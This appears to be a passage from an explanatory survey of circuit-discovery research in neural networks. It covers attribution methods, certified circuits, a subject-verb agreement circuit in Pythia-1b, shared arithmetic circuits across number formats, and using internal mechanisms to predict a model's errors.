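EAP-IG score = total change in activity × average gradient

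CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in activity during that step)

Suppose an edge's activity rises from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 4 × 1 = 4. CEAP gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, which is how much the output rises if the gradient is constant within each step. EAP-IG is wrong here because it treats the activity as changing equally in both steps.

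Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP ranks them in the same order as patching them one at a time would. EAP-IG can get this order wrong. Later layers of a real network mix the contributions, so the theorem supports using CEAP there but doesn't guarantee its results. For each task, the researchers tested CEAP on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000, using four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, and were comparably faithful.

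CEAP is only a partial remedy. Different templates can still produce different circuits. CEAP also scores edges one at a time, so when two routes are redundant, it can still rank both too low.

### Overlap and transfer between discourse relations

If edges are partly interchangeable, the overlap between circuits should poorly predict how well they transfer. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, tested this on relations between clauses. Given "Bob is hungry" and the word "so", the model should choose "he goes to the canteen". Given "but", it should choose "the canteen is closed". They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium for the task and used a corpus of newspaper text to find circuits for 13 relations, such as reason, result and contrast. Circuits with about 200 edges reached a faithfulness of around 0.9.

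They then ran each relation's circuit on the other 12 relations. The correlation between edge overlap and faithfulness was −0.007, so circuits that shared more edges did not transfer better to each other's relations. However, most pairs shared between 80 and 120 of their 200 edges (an overlap of 0.25 to 0.43), and a correlation that exists over a wider range might not show up in such a narrow one.

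Overlap predicted faithfulness better when Miao and Kan applied the newspaper circuits to other collections of text. For one collection with the same labeling system but different genres, the correlation was 0.44, so overlap accounts for about a fifth of the variation in faithfulness.

The hardest collection consisted of chat messages from the board game Catan, in which players trade resources. On these chats, the newspaper circuits reached a faithfulness of only about 0.5 with 100 edges, but with about 200 they came close to circuits found on the chats. A newspaper circuit limited to 30 edges failed on a message offering clay, in which the player left out "I" before "think". Such omissions are rare in newspapers but common in informal bargaining. Adding edges seems to have made up for much of the difference, as it did with rare words in the copying task.

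### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability by leaving out every component whose selection depends too much on the sample. Their method works with any search. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, they use it as follows:

1. Take 50 images of one class, such as crocodiles, and delete each with a probability of 60%.
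2. Run the search on the remaining images, about 20 on average.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Certify a component as "in" if the counts show that the search selects it more than 95% of the time, and as "out" if they show that the search rejects it more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the components certified as "in". Abstaining on a component leaves open whether it belongs, but in practice excludes it from the circuit.

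The guarantee concerns edits to the discovery set. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one example. A replacement image appears in only 40% of the random subsets, so it can change the result of at most 40% of the searches. A component selected in more than 95% of searches will still be selected in more than 55%. With two edits, up to 64% of the searches could change, so a majority is no longer certain. The general formula is:

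number of edits covered = log(1.5 − required share) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

For a required share of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, the guarantee for images covers one edit to the 50 discovery images. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the researchers estimate the shares from a finite number of searches.

According to the theorem, the certified decision stays the same after the edit, but the proof shows only that a majority of searches still agree with it. Suppose a search always selects a neuron unless one particular image is present. If that image is not in the discovery set, the neuron is certified as "in". If the image then replaces one of the 50 in the set, only 60% of the searches select the neuron. This is still a majority, but repeating the whole procedure would lead to abstention.

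In GPT-2 small, the researchers used 100 discovery prompts and much higher deletion probabilities, which gave guarantees against 8 to 59 edits. At a deletion probability of 99%, a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets are empty. The search's output for an empty subset therefore strongly affects which components qualify.

In every case, the guarantee covers which components the search selects, not how the network or the circuit behaves on any new input. A buyer could learn from it that replacing one familiar bargain in the discovery set would not turn a majority for a component into a minority, but could not learn what the agent will do in an unfamiliar bargain.

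### Accuracy on shifted images

Anani and colleagues tested circuits on new inputs separately. They found circuits for 100 classes of ordinary photographs in ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier. They then ran each circuit on five sets of images with the same class label and recorded how often it gave that label. Only four of the sets contain new images, because the fifth consists of the ordinary photographs they had used to find the circuits. As a baseline, they used circuits found by the same search without certification.

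| Images | Full model | Baseline circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects outside the list of classes (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

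The certified circuits were smaller than the baseline and scored higher on every set. They also did better than circuits made of every component that more than half of the searches selected, so the improvement did not come only from averaging many searches.

However, these scores do not measure how well a circuit explains the model. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits gave the correct label 94% of the time and the full model did so only 7% of the time, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. A circuit that predicted the model's behaviour would have failed on most of those images too. Similarly, the IOI circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than GPT-2 did on sentences that repeat both names.

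The test also used only images from the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. Ruling this out would require running the circuit on pictures of other things to see whether it labels those "crocodile" too. The last row of the table suggests that this check matters, because the objects there belong to none of the classifier's classes, so a high score can't mean that the circuit recognised them correctly.

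The researchers' visualisations suggest that in the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded mainly to watch faces, and many of those that abstention left out responded to hands and wrists. Removing these neurons may produce a better watch detector. But if the full model uses wrists to recognise watches, these neurons help explain its answers, including its mistakes on watches that nobody is wearing.

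The gains also depended on the network. In a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. In GPT-2 small, certified and baseline circuits both reached 100% accuracy on familiar prompts, but the certified ones needed 38–75% fewer edges. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuit scored 91%, the baseline circuit 85% and the full model 79%. For both methods, the researchers report the circuit size that scored best on each set of prompts or images, which nobody could choose in advance for new inputs.

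## A grammar circuit that carries over to natural text

The best evidence that a circuit describes a network beyond the prompts used to find it comes from a grammar circuit. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a language model with 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons (single units). Using one type of sentence, they found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Changing the activity of these 19 components also changes which verb the full model predicts in other types of sentence, including sentences from Wikipedia.

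### Building the circuit

Every prompt in the discovery set is about people and has a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb the model has to predict, as in "The guard near the doctors". Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural ("The guards near the doctors"). The researchers compare the probabilities of "is", "was" and "has" with those of "are", "were" and "have". Pythia-1b gets both prompts right in 94.8% of pairs.

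Yao and colleagues used 400 such pairs to rank neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. They added a few neurons found by another method, for a total of 21 candidates, then removed the three that mattered least. They acknowledge that this involved several judgment calls, and say that the circuit is not the model's complete mechanism for agreement because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information.

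The hand selection probably didn't inflate the results on other sentences much, because all 18 neurons are among the top 35 in the automatic rankings and the pruning used only the original sentence type. But selecting by hand makes the procedure hard to repeat on another task.

### The path from subject to verb

In "The guards near the doctor", after which the model should predict "are", the signal takes this path:

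1. At "guards", the first MLP layer probably works out that the noun is plural. The circuit leaves this layer out, because ablating it does unusually severe damage to the model's predictions.
2. Ten neurons in later layers, also at "guards", amplify the plural signal. One of them has an average activity of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns.
3. At "doctor", the last word, head 13.7 copies the signal from earlier positions. It gets about twice as much from "guards" as from "near", where the signal has also arrived by this stage.
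4. Eight neurons in the last two layers, also at "doctor", affect the choice of verb. Three favour the right form. One of these is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", and the other two are active after singular subjects. The remaining five work against the right form, and ablating all five strengthens the model's preference for it by about 25%.

The ten neurons at the subject barely activate on singular nouns, so the circuit seems to represent "singular" as the absence of a plural signal. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached a similar view of the much smaller Pythia-70m. When they removed the plural signal from a noun, the model produced singular verbs, but manipulating the singular signal had less effect. They found similar results in two larger models.

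The circuit doesn't explain how head 13.7 finds the subject. A plural "doctors" would presumably activate the same ten neurons, yet the head takes almost nothing from that position. Whatever directs it to "guards" lies outside the 19 components. The final model's errors occur when the other noun differs in number from the subject, and because of this gap, the circuit can't be used to predict which of those sentences the model will get wrong.

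### Necessity and sufficiency

Both of the paper's measures use the agreement gap, which is the average of ln(probability of the right verb / probability of the wrong verb). The gap is 3.48 on the original sentence type, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of the right verb.

necessity = (gap − gap with the circuit mean-ablated) / gap

sufficiency = (gap − gap after a swap) / (gap − gap on the partner sentence)

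In a swap, the circuit's components take their activity from the partner sentence while the rest of the model processes the original. The partner's gap is computed with the same two verbs in the same order, so it is −3.48. Ablating the circuit lowers the gap to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Swapping lowers it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 5.77/6.96, or 83%. After the swap, the model prefers the verb that is wrong for the original sentence by about 10 to 1.

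For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on head 13.7 and every MLP neuron in the same parts of the network, about 6,000 times as many neurons. This raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

These tests leave the rest of the network running, so the sufficiency they show is not the same as faithfulness. They show that the model's choice of verb depends heavily on the circuit, but not that the circuit could make the choice alone.

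| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | "The walls of the nave" | 73% | 82% |

The scores for relative clauses are the most impressive, because the circuit does about as well on these sentences as on the original type despite their different structure. The circuit also works with new words, with a sufficiency of 82% for 13 new subject nouns and 85% for 36 new pairs of verbs. Sufficiency was between 81% and 88% when the sentences included added adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office".

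The researchers took 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a partner for each by hand. All 80 begin with "The" and the subject, and in 76 of them a preposition comes next, as in the original template. The vocabulary is much more varied than the template's, and some phrases are far longer, such as "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005". These openings are therefore good evidence that the circuit isn't limited to sentences about guards and doctors, but they add little evidence about how it handles new sentence structures.

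Measuring necessity as well as sufficiency guards against mistaking a direction that can change a model's output for one the model normally uses to produce it. Solinsky and Pakhomov nearly made this mistake. They found a direction in Pythia-70m's activity that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it at the end of sentences with a relative clause. In ordinary runs, however, it followed the number of the noun inside the clause, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the main subject. Yao and colleagues' swaps are less prone to this error because they insert only activity that the model produces on a partner sentence.

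### Adverbs and simple sentences

The circuit does much worse when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency falls to 42%, and after a swap the model still slightly favours the original verb on average. The full model's agreement gap is a little larger with the adverb than without it, so its behaviour gives no sign that the circuit explanation fails here.

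Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the output may be specific to predictions that follow a noun phrase. Their results count against this, because "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb and the circuit's sufficiency there is 80%. Perhaps the model uses other neurons after adverbs in particular, or the number signal reaches the adverb through another head. The test swaps all 19 components together, so it can't show which part of the circuit fails. The researchers propose keeping the earlier components fixed and searching for new neurons near the output.

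On simple sentences, the agreement gap is larger (6.49), and ablating the circuit removes 67% of it. The model still prefers the right verb by more than 8 to 1, compared with only about 2 to 1 after the same ablation on the original sentence type. Other components evidently contribute a good deal when the verb comes directly after its subject.

The researchers also transferred the circuit's activity between sentence types, always from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, activity from relative clauses had a sufficiency of 95–97%, compared with 84% for activity from other sentences of that type. Activity from simple sentences reached only 53–59% in the other types, but activity from those types reached 85–93% in simple sentences. A likely reason is that the subject of a simple sentence is also the last word, so head 13.7 does not need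 to carry the subject's number from an earlier position.

### The circuit changes while behaviour stays the same

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, throughout training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b already got 99.0% of the pairs right. Its accuracy and agreement gap changed little after that, but the circuit kept changing.

Yao and colleagues estimated how many neurons at the subject they needed for at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. The number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end. The main head also changed from 15.7 to 13.7. Taking the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, head 15.7 fell from 49% at step 2,000 to 4% at the end, while head 13.7 rose from less than 4% to 67%. Many of the neurons that had sent the signal through head 15.7 now sent it through head 13.7.

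An accurate explanation of the early model would therefore have identified the wrong head for the final one. Similarly, if the owner trains an agent further after the buyer has inspected its weights, the agent may behave the same in every familiar bargain even though the components the buyer examined no longer produce that behaviour. Repeating the behavioural tests would not reveal the change, so the buyer would have to inspect the new weights.

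In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random starting points, the leading head changed in six and stayed the same in four. One of the six had a sudden setback during training that did not affect agreement. None of the 12 subject neurons in that run's circuit at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final circuit.

Other studies have mixed results. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in three models with about a billion parameters. The ability appeared early, but the first and final sets of heads overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.33. In one model, the overlap was low because new heads joined, and none dropped out. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a model with 124 million parameters kept the same five induction heads when its training continued on a similar collection of text.

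*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced circuits for subject-verb agreement and three other tasks through Pythia's training checkpoints. Yao and colleagues summarise it as finding that the algorithm stays stable while the circuit's components and size can change. Their own circuit roughly fits this description, since a head in a late layer carries the subject's number to the last word both early and late in training.

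### Why GPT-2 small gave a different result

For the same task in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. The choice of sentences is probably an important reason their result differs from Yao and colleagues'. The verb directly follows its subject in six of Wu and colleagues' 15 pairs of templates, and other words separate the two in the remaining nine. Words also separate them in four of the five sentence types that Yao and colleagues tested, and the circuit scores lowest on the fifth, the simple sentence. Five of Wu and colleagues' six adjacent pairs also resemble "The teachers the parent", where the next verb must agree with "parent" and not "teachers". Yao and colleagues tested no sentences of this kind.

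Earlier work supports this explanation. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found two mechanisms for agreement in GPT-2, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. In Pythia-70M, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found significant overlap between the circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, but less overlap between these and the circuits for simple sentences and for agreement inside a relative clause. Wu and colleagues do not say which templates belong to which group, so it is unclear whether their groups follow the same division.

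The models differ too, and some networks may have a more unified mechanism than others. The 2021 paper found a single mechanism in XLNet, another language model. But Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, so the difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families can't fully explain the different results. Pythia-1b is several times larger than either model they used for this comparison, and nobody has run the same test across these sizes.

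The two studies also measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared the edges of separate circuits, whereas Yao and colleagues measured one circuit's effect on new sentences and don't know how much a circuit from a fresh search would overlap with it. Circuits can overlap little and still share a mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed for rare and common words. Noise in the search is unlikely to explain the low overlap between Wu and colleagues' groups, though, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

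Wu and colleagues tested transfer directly by ablating everything outside the borrowed circuit, while Yao and colleagues' direct test left the rest of the network running, including whatever directs head 13.7 to the subject. The mechanism that directs the head could differ between sentence types without lowering Yao and colleagues' scores much. Both findings could therefore hold in a single model if it located the subject in several ways but sent the subject's number through one shared channel. Running Yao and colleagues' swaps on all 15 pairs of templates in GPT-2 small would show whether that model has such a channel.

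## Arithmetic in digits and in words

Yao and colleagues' swaps showed that a circuit found on one type of sentence influences a model's answers on other types, but only on average. The swaps don't show which individual answers will be right. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which sums a model would get right. They found a circuit using sums written in digits, then measured how strongly it contributed when the same sums were written in words.

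The researchers wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers, half of which require carrying. Each problem appears in digits ("44 + 22 ="), in English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), and in Spanish and Italian words. Every prompt included one solved example in the same format. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Every model followed this order, apart from possible ties between languages. Some larger models have a similar weakness. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, replaced ordinary digits with those of 20 other scripts, and the accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, fell by roughly 66–87%. In a separate test, the same models correctly converted 77–92% of such numbers into ordinary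 digits, so reading the numbers was not the only difficulty.

### Finding the numeric circuit

De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of activation patching, on single units, which here are MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt. The partner of each prompt is the same sum with every sign flipped, so "44 + 22 =" goes with "44 − 22 =". The procedure has four steps:

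1. Run both prompts and record the model's own answers, say 66 and 22.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second, as ln P(66) − ln P(22). Rescale this preference so that it is 0 on the minus prompt and 1 on the plus prompt.
3. Score every unit. The attribution is the unit's activity on the plus prompt minus its activity on the minus prompt, multiplied by the gradient of the rescaled preference on the minus prompt.
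4. Average each unit's scores over all the sums in digits. The top 1% of units are the numeric circuit.

For example, if a unit's activity is 2.0 on the plus prompt and 0.5 on the minus prompt, and the gradient is 0.04, its attribution is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. Patching that unit alone should move the model about 6% of the way from preferring 22 to preferring 66.

The usual method measures the model's preference for the correct answer. De Varda and colleagues use the model's own answers instead, because most of its answers in words are wrong and they want to find the units it uses. They exclude sums whose two prompts get the same answer from the model or have different numbers of tokens.

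As with any patching, a unit that responds to "44" the same way in both prompts scores zero. Units that act only at earlier positions, where the model reads the numbers, are not scored.

### Overlap and engagement on one sum

Overlap compares the numeric circuit with the top 1% of units for another format. Engagement, which the paper calls loading, is the total attribution of the numeric circuit's units on a single sum.

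Take an invented network with 300 units, so that each circuit has three. The table lists the only four units with high scores.

| Unit | Average score, digits | Average score, English | Score on "forty-four plus twenty-two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The numeric circuit consists of units A, B and C, and the English circuit consists of A, B and D. They share two of four distinct units, so their overlap is 0.5. The numeric circuit's engagement on this sum is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.18. Unit D also affects the answer but is not included, because it isn't in the numeric circuit.

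Since the preference always runs from 0 to 1, engagement is roughly the share of the model's preference that passes through the numeric circuit. It measures support for the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Overlap across formats and models

The average overlap with the numeric circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Circuits of equal size with these overlaps share about 25%, 14% and 13% of their units. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same method on larger models with a stricter cutoff of 0.1%. They found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as arithmetic and computer code, and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. By this rough comparison, the circuits for sums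 in English words and in digits overlap about as much as the circuits for two different formal tasks.

The order of the overlaps matches the order of the accuracies in every model. But only three formats are in words, and Spanish and Italian have almost the same overlap even though the median accuracy in Spanish is more than twice that in Italian.

Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation across the 13 models was 0.75 in English (p = 0.003) and 0.58 in Spanish (p = 0.04). In Italian it was 0.47, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). With so few models, the Italian result is compatible both with no relationship and with one as strong as in English. The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models may have both more overlap and better Italian for other reasons. The researchers don't report a comparison that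 controls for size.

### Predicting which sums the model gets right

Comparing sums within one model avoids this problem. In every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers, the numeric circuit was more engaged on the sums the model got right than on those it got wrong.

| Format | Models with a significant positive correlation | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
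| English | 12 of 13 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Spanish | 11 of 13 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| Italian | 9 of 13 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.50 |

The medians and ranges cover only the significant correlations. In a model that solves 36% of the English sums, a correlation of 0.38 means that average engagement is about 0.8 standard deviations higher on correct sums than on wrong ones, though the two groups still overlap a good deal.

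Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also patched the circuit directly. While the model read the minus prompt, they set the numeric circuit's units to their activity from the plus prompt and measured how much of the preference for the plus answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, more of the preference returned on sums the model got right than on sums it got wrong. This relationship was much weaker when they patched random units from the same layers.

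De Varda and colleagues also conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. When engagement is low, accuracy is near zero. As engagement rises, accuracy rises, but so does uncertainty about whether a given answer is right.

The low accuracies explain part of this asymmetry. If the chance of a right answer rises from 1% to 50%, success becomes more likely but the outcome becomes harder to predict. In Italian, always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for the median model, without looking inside it. Near-zero accuracy at low engagement is more informative in English, where the median model solves over a third of the sums.

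A further test suggests that engagement also predicts correctness when most answers are right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers drew new samples in which the model had solved exactly 80% of the sums in each format. The correlation between engagement and correctness was 0.38 in English and Italian and 0.30 in Spanish. Circuits found on sums in words also predicted correctness in every other format, including digits. This is consistent with all four formats drawing on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

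But the circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. A numeric circuit found only on the 400 problems the model got wrong had correlations of −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10, while one found on the 1,600 it got right did as well as the one from all 2,000. The smaller sample may account for some of the difference; the researchers didn't check this with a circuit from 400 problems the model got right.

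If these results carried over to bargaining, the buyer who inspects an agent's weights would need to identify the circuit using bargains in which the agent kept its promise. Low engagement of that circuit in an unfamiliar bargain would then be a reason to doubt the agent's promise, but high engagement would not guarantee that the agent would keep it.

### Comparison with probes and answer entropy

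Engagement is worth measuring only if simpler signals don't work as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared it with two probes and two measures of confidence. The probes were small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The confidence measures were the average log-probability of the answer and the answer entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

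The researchers put all five predictors into one regression and divided the explained variation in correctness among them. Engagement matched or exceeded both probes in all three languages. Entropy was the strongest of the other predictors:

| Format | Explained by engagement | Explained by answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

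Entropy is thus about as good a predictor as engagement in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. It also needs only one run of the model, while engagement needs two runs, a gradient calculation and a suitable partner prompt. Engagement still adds information, since it remained significant in all three languages when the regression included the other four predictors.

The comparison with probes is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes were trained on 2,000 sums in digits and then tested on sums in words, where their training may not apply. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that probes trained on plain three-digit sums were still over 80% accurate on equations inside worked solutions to word problems, but the numbers in those equations were still in digits. A probe trained on some sums in words might do better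 than engagement, but someone would first have to label the answers.

When labelled examples are available, richer information about circuits can predict errors much better than entropy does. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the structure of the graph behind each step of a calculation. Given one right and one wrong arithmetic step, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative and 60% for entropy. However, the signs of error differed greatly between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on one kind may not work on another.

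### Circuit stability as a predictor

Earlier work had used circuits to predict accuracy on whole groups of problems. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores each edge by importance instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. Stability is the average rank correlation between these scores for two randomly chosen kinds of problem. It is high if the same edges matter most across the different kinds.

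Sun sorted additions for Gemma-2-2b into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. A model that applied the rule a + b = b + a should treat a long number plus a short one like the reverse. But the edge scores for these two cases fell into separate families, so Sun expected a gap in accuracy. On 1,000 sums per group, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, and accuracy was higher when the longer number came first.

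Sun's experiments with logical expressions in another small model, phi-1.5, show that instability doesn't always predict failure. Adding brackets to expressions that contain only "not" never changes their value, but when brackets were added the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions with both "not" and "and", brackets can change the value. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy was stable. Sun argues that a good model should change its circuit only in the second case. Predicting from stability therefore requires knowing in advance which problems call for the same procedure, which is easy for addition but much harder for bargaining.

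Comparing circuits across kinds of input has also worked for images. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers by how consistent each class's circuit was across styles of picture and how distinct it was from other classes' circuits. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles. Such a score can help in choosing between models, but it doesn't identify which pictures the chosen model will get wrong.

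### Why an engaged circuit can give a wrong answer

The units' computations may explain why engaging them doesn't guarantee success. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B and concluded that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules. About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network are enough for most of its arithmetic performance, and 91% of these neurons fit a simple rule.

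For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron works out 158, but the small increases to its score add up. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems.

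Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The sums it got wrong matched more of the neurons' rules on average, so a lack of relevant rules did not cause the errors. But on those sums the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the answer's score too little.

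This could produce the asymmetry. Suppose some neurons favour results from 150 to 180 and others favour results ending in 8. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 all fit. If the correct answer is 158 and the remaining neurons distinguish these numbers poorly, the model may answer 168 even with the circuit strongly engaged. Without these neurons, it has little chance of reaching 158. De Varda and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by checking which rules fail when engagement is high but the answer is wrong.

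Carrying is another possible explanation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they replaced the units group's activity in Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. Such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of trials for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. When the inserted activity came from a sum with a carry, the digit usually changed without the carry, which suggests that other components handle carrying. A model could therefore use all three groups on 47 + 25 and still answer 62 instead of 72.

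Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the narrow rules are fragments of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified procedure, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. All three accounts place most of the calculation in MLP neurons in the middle and later layers, so we can't tell which is right from a list of the units with high attribution.

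De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measure which units two formats engage, not what those units compute, and that they have no theory of why engagement predicts success or when it should stop doing so. Low engagement might not mean that the model has switched to another way of adding. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits for tasks, including sums, given as text and as pictures. The circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, but the parts that handled the question and produced the answer were interchangeable. The important difference was in how the models processed the text or picture. If number words cause the same kind of trouble, the fault may lie in the earlier positions that de Varda and colleagues did not score, and weak engagement at the end may only be a result of it.

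## Predicting a model's errors on changed inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) began with mechanisms that researchers at least partly understood, unlike de Varda and colleagues. They located each mechanism using familiar prompts, then used it to predict which of the model's answers to changed prompts would be right. On eight of ten kinds of change, this worked better than using the model's confidence or classifiers trained on its internal activity.

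### Two checks behind a price question

One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $3 and $8? Item: $5." A person could check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and say yes only if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, a quantity inside the procedure whose value affects the answer. The two checks and the rule for combining them form a high-level causal model, a short description of how the network might solve the task. Earlier work had found these two checks in another language model, Alpaca.

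Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for where a network stores such a variable. It uses a form of activation patching that, at one word and layer, replaces only the part of the residual stream that lies along a few chosen directions.

Suppose the familiar prompt asks whether a $10 item costs between $3 and $8. The answer is "No", and only the upper check fails. Another prompt asks whether a $6 item costs between $4 and $9, and both checks succeed. DAS combines the two states like this:

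new state = first state − first state's part along the directions + second state's part along the directions

If the directions encode the upper check, the model should now answer "Yes" about the $10 item, because the lower check was already true. Training adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, so that such swaps produce the high-level model's predicted answer as often as possible. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs made from 1,024 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The best setting for each check used a single direction, at the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12.

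### Counting how often the expected answer follows

The main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model's answer to a new prompt came from the mechanism found on familiar ones. It needs a verified set of familiar prompts that the model answered correctly and for which the value of each variable is known. Suppose the new prompt replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign and asks whether a ₤5 item costs between ₤3 and ₤8, and the model answers "Yes".

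1. Work out what the variables must be if the model used the two checks. For "Yes", both must be true.
2. Save the part of the new prompt's residual stream that encodes the upper check.
3. Insert it into a run on a verified prompt where only the upper check fails. The answer should change from "No" to "Yes".
4. Repeat this on other verified prompts, then test the lower check in the same way, using prompts where only the lower check fails.
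5. Calculate the share of runs that gave the expected answer.

score = runs that gave the expected answer / all runs with an inserted value

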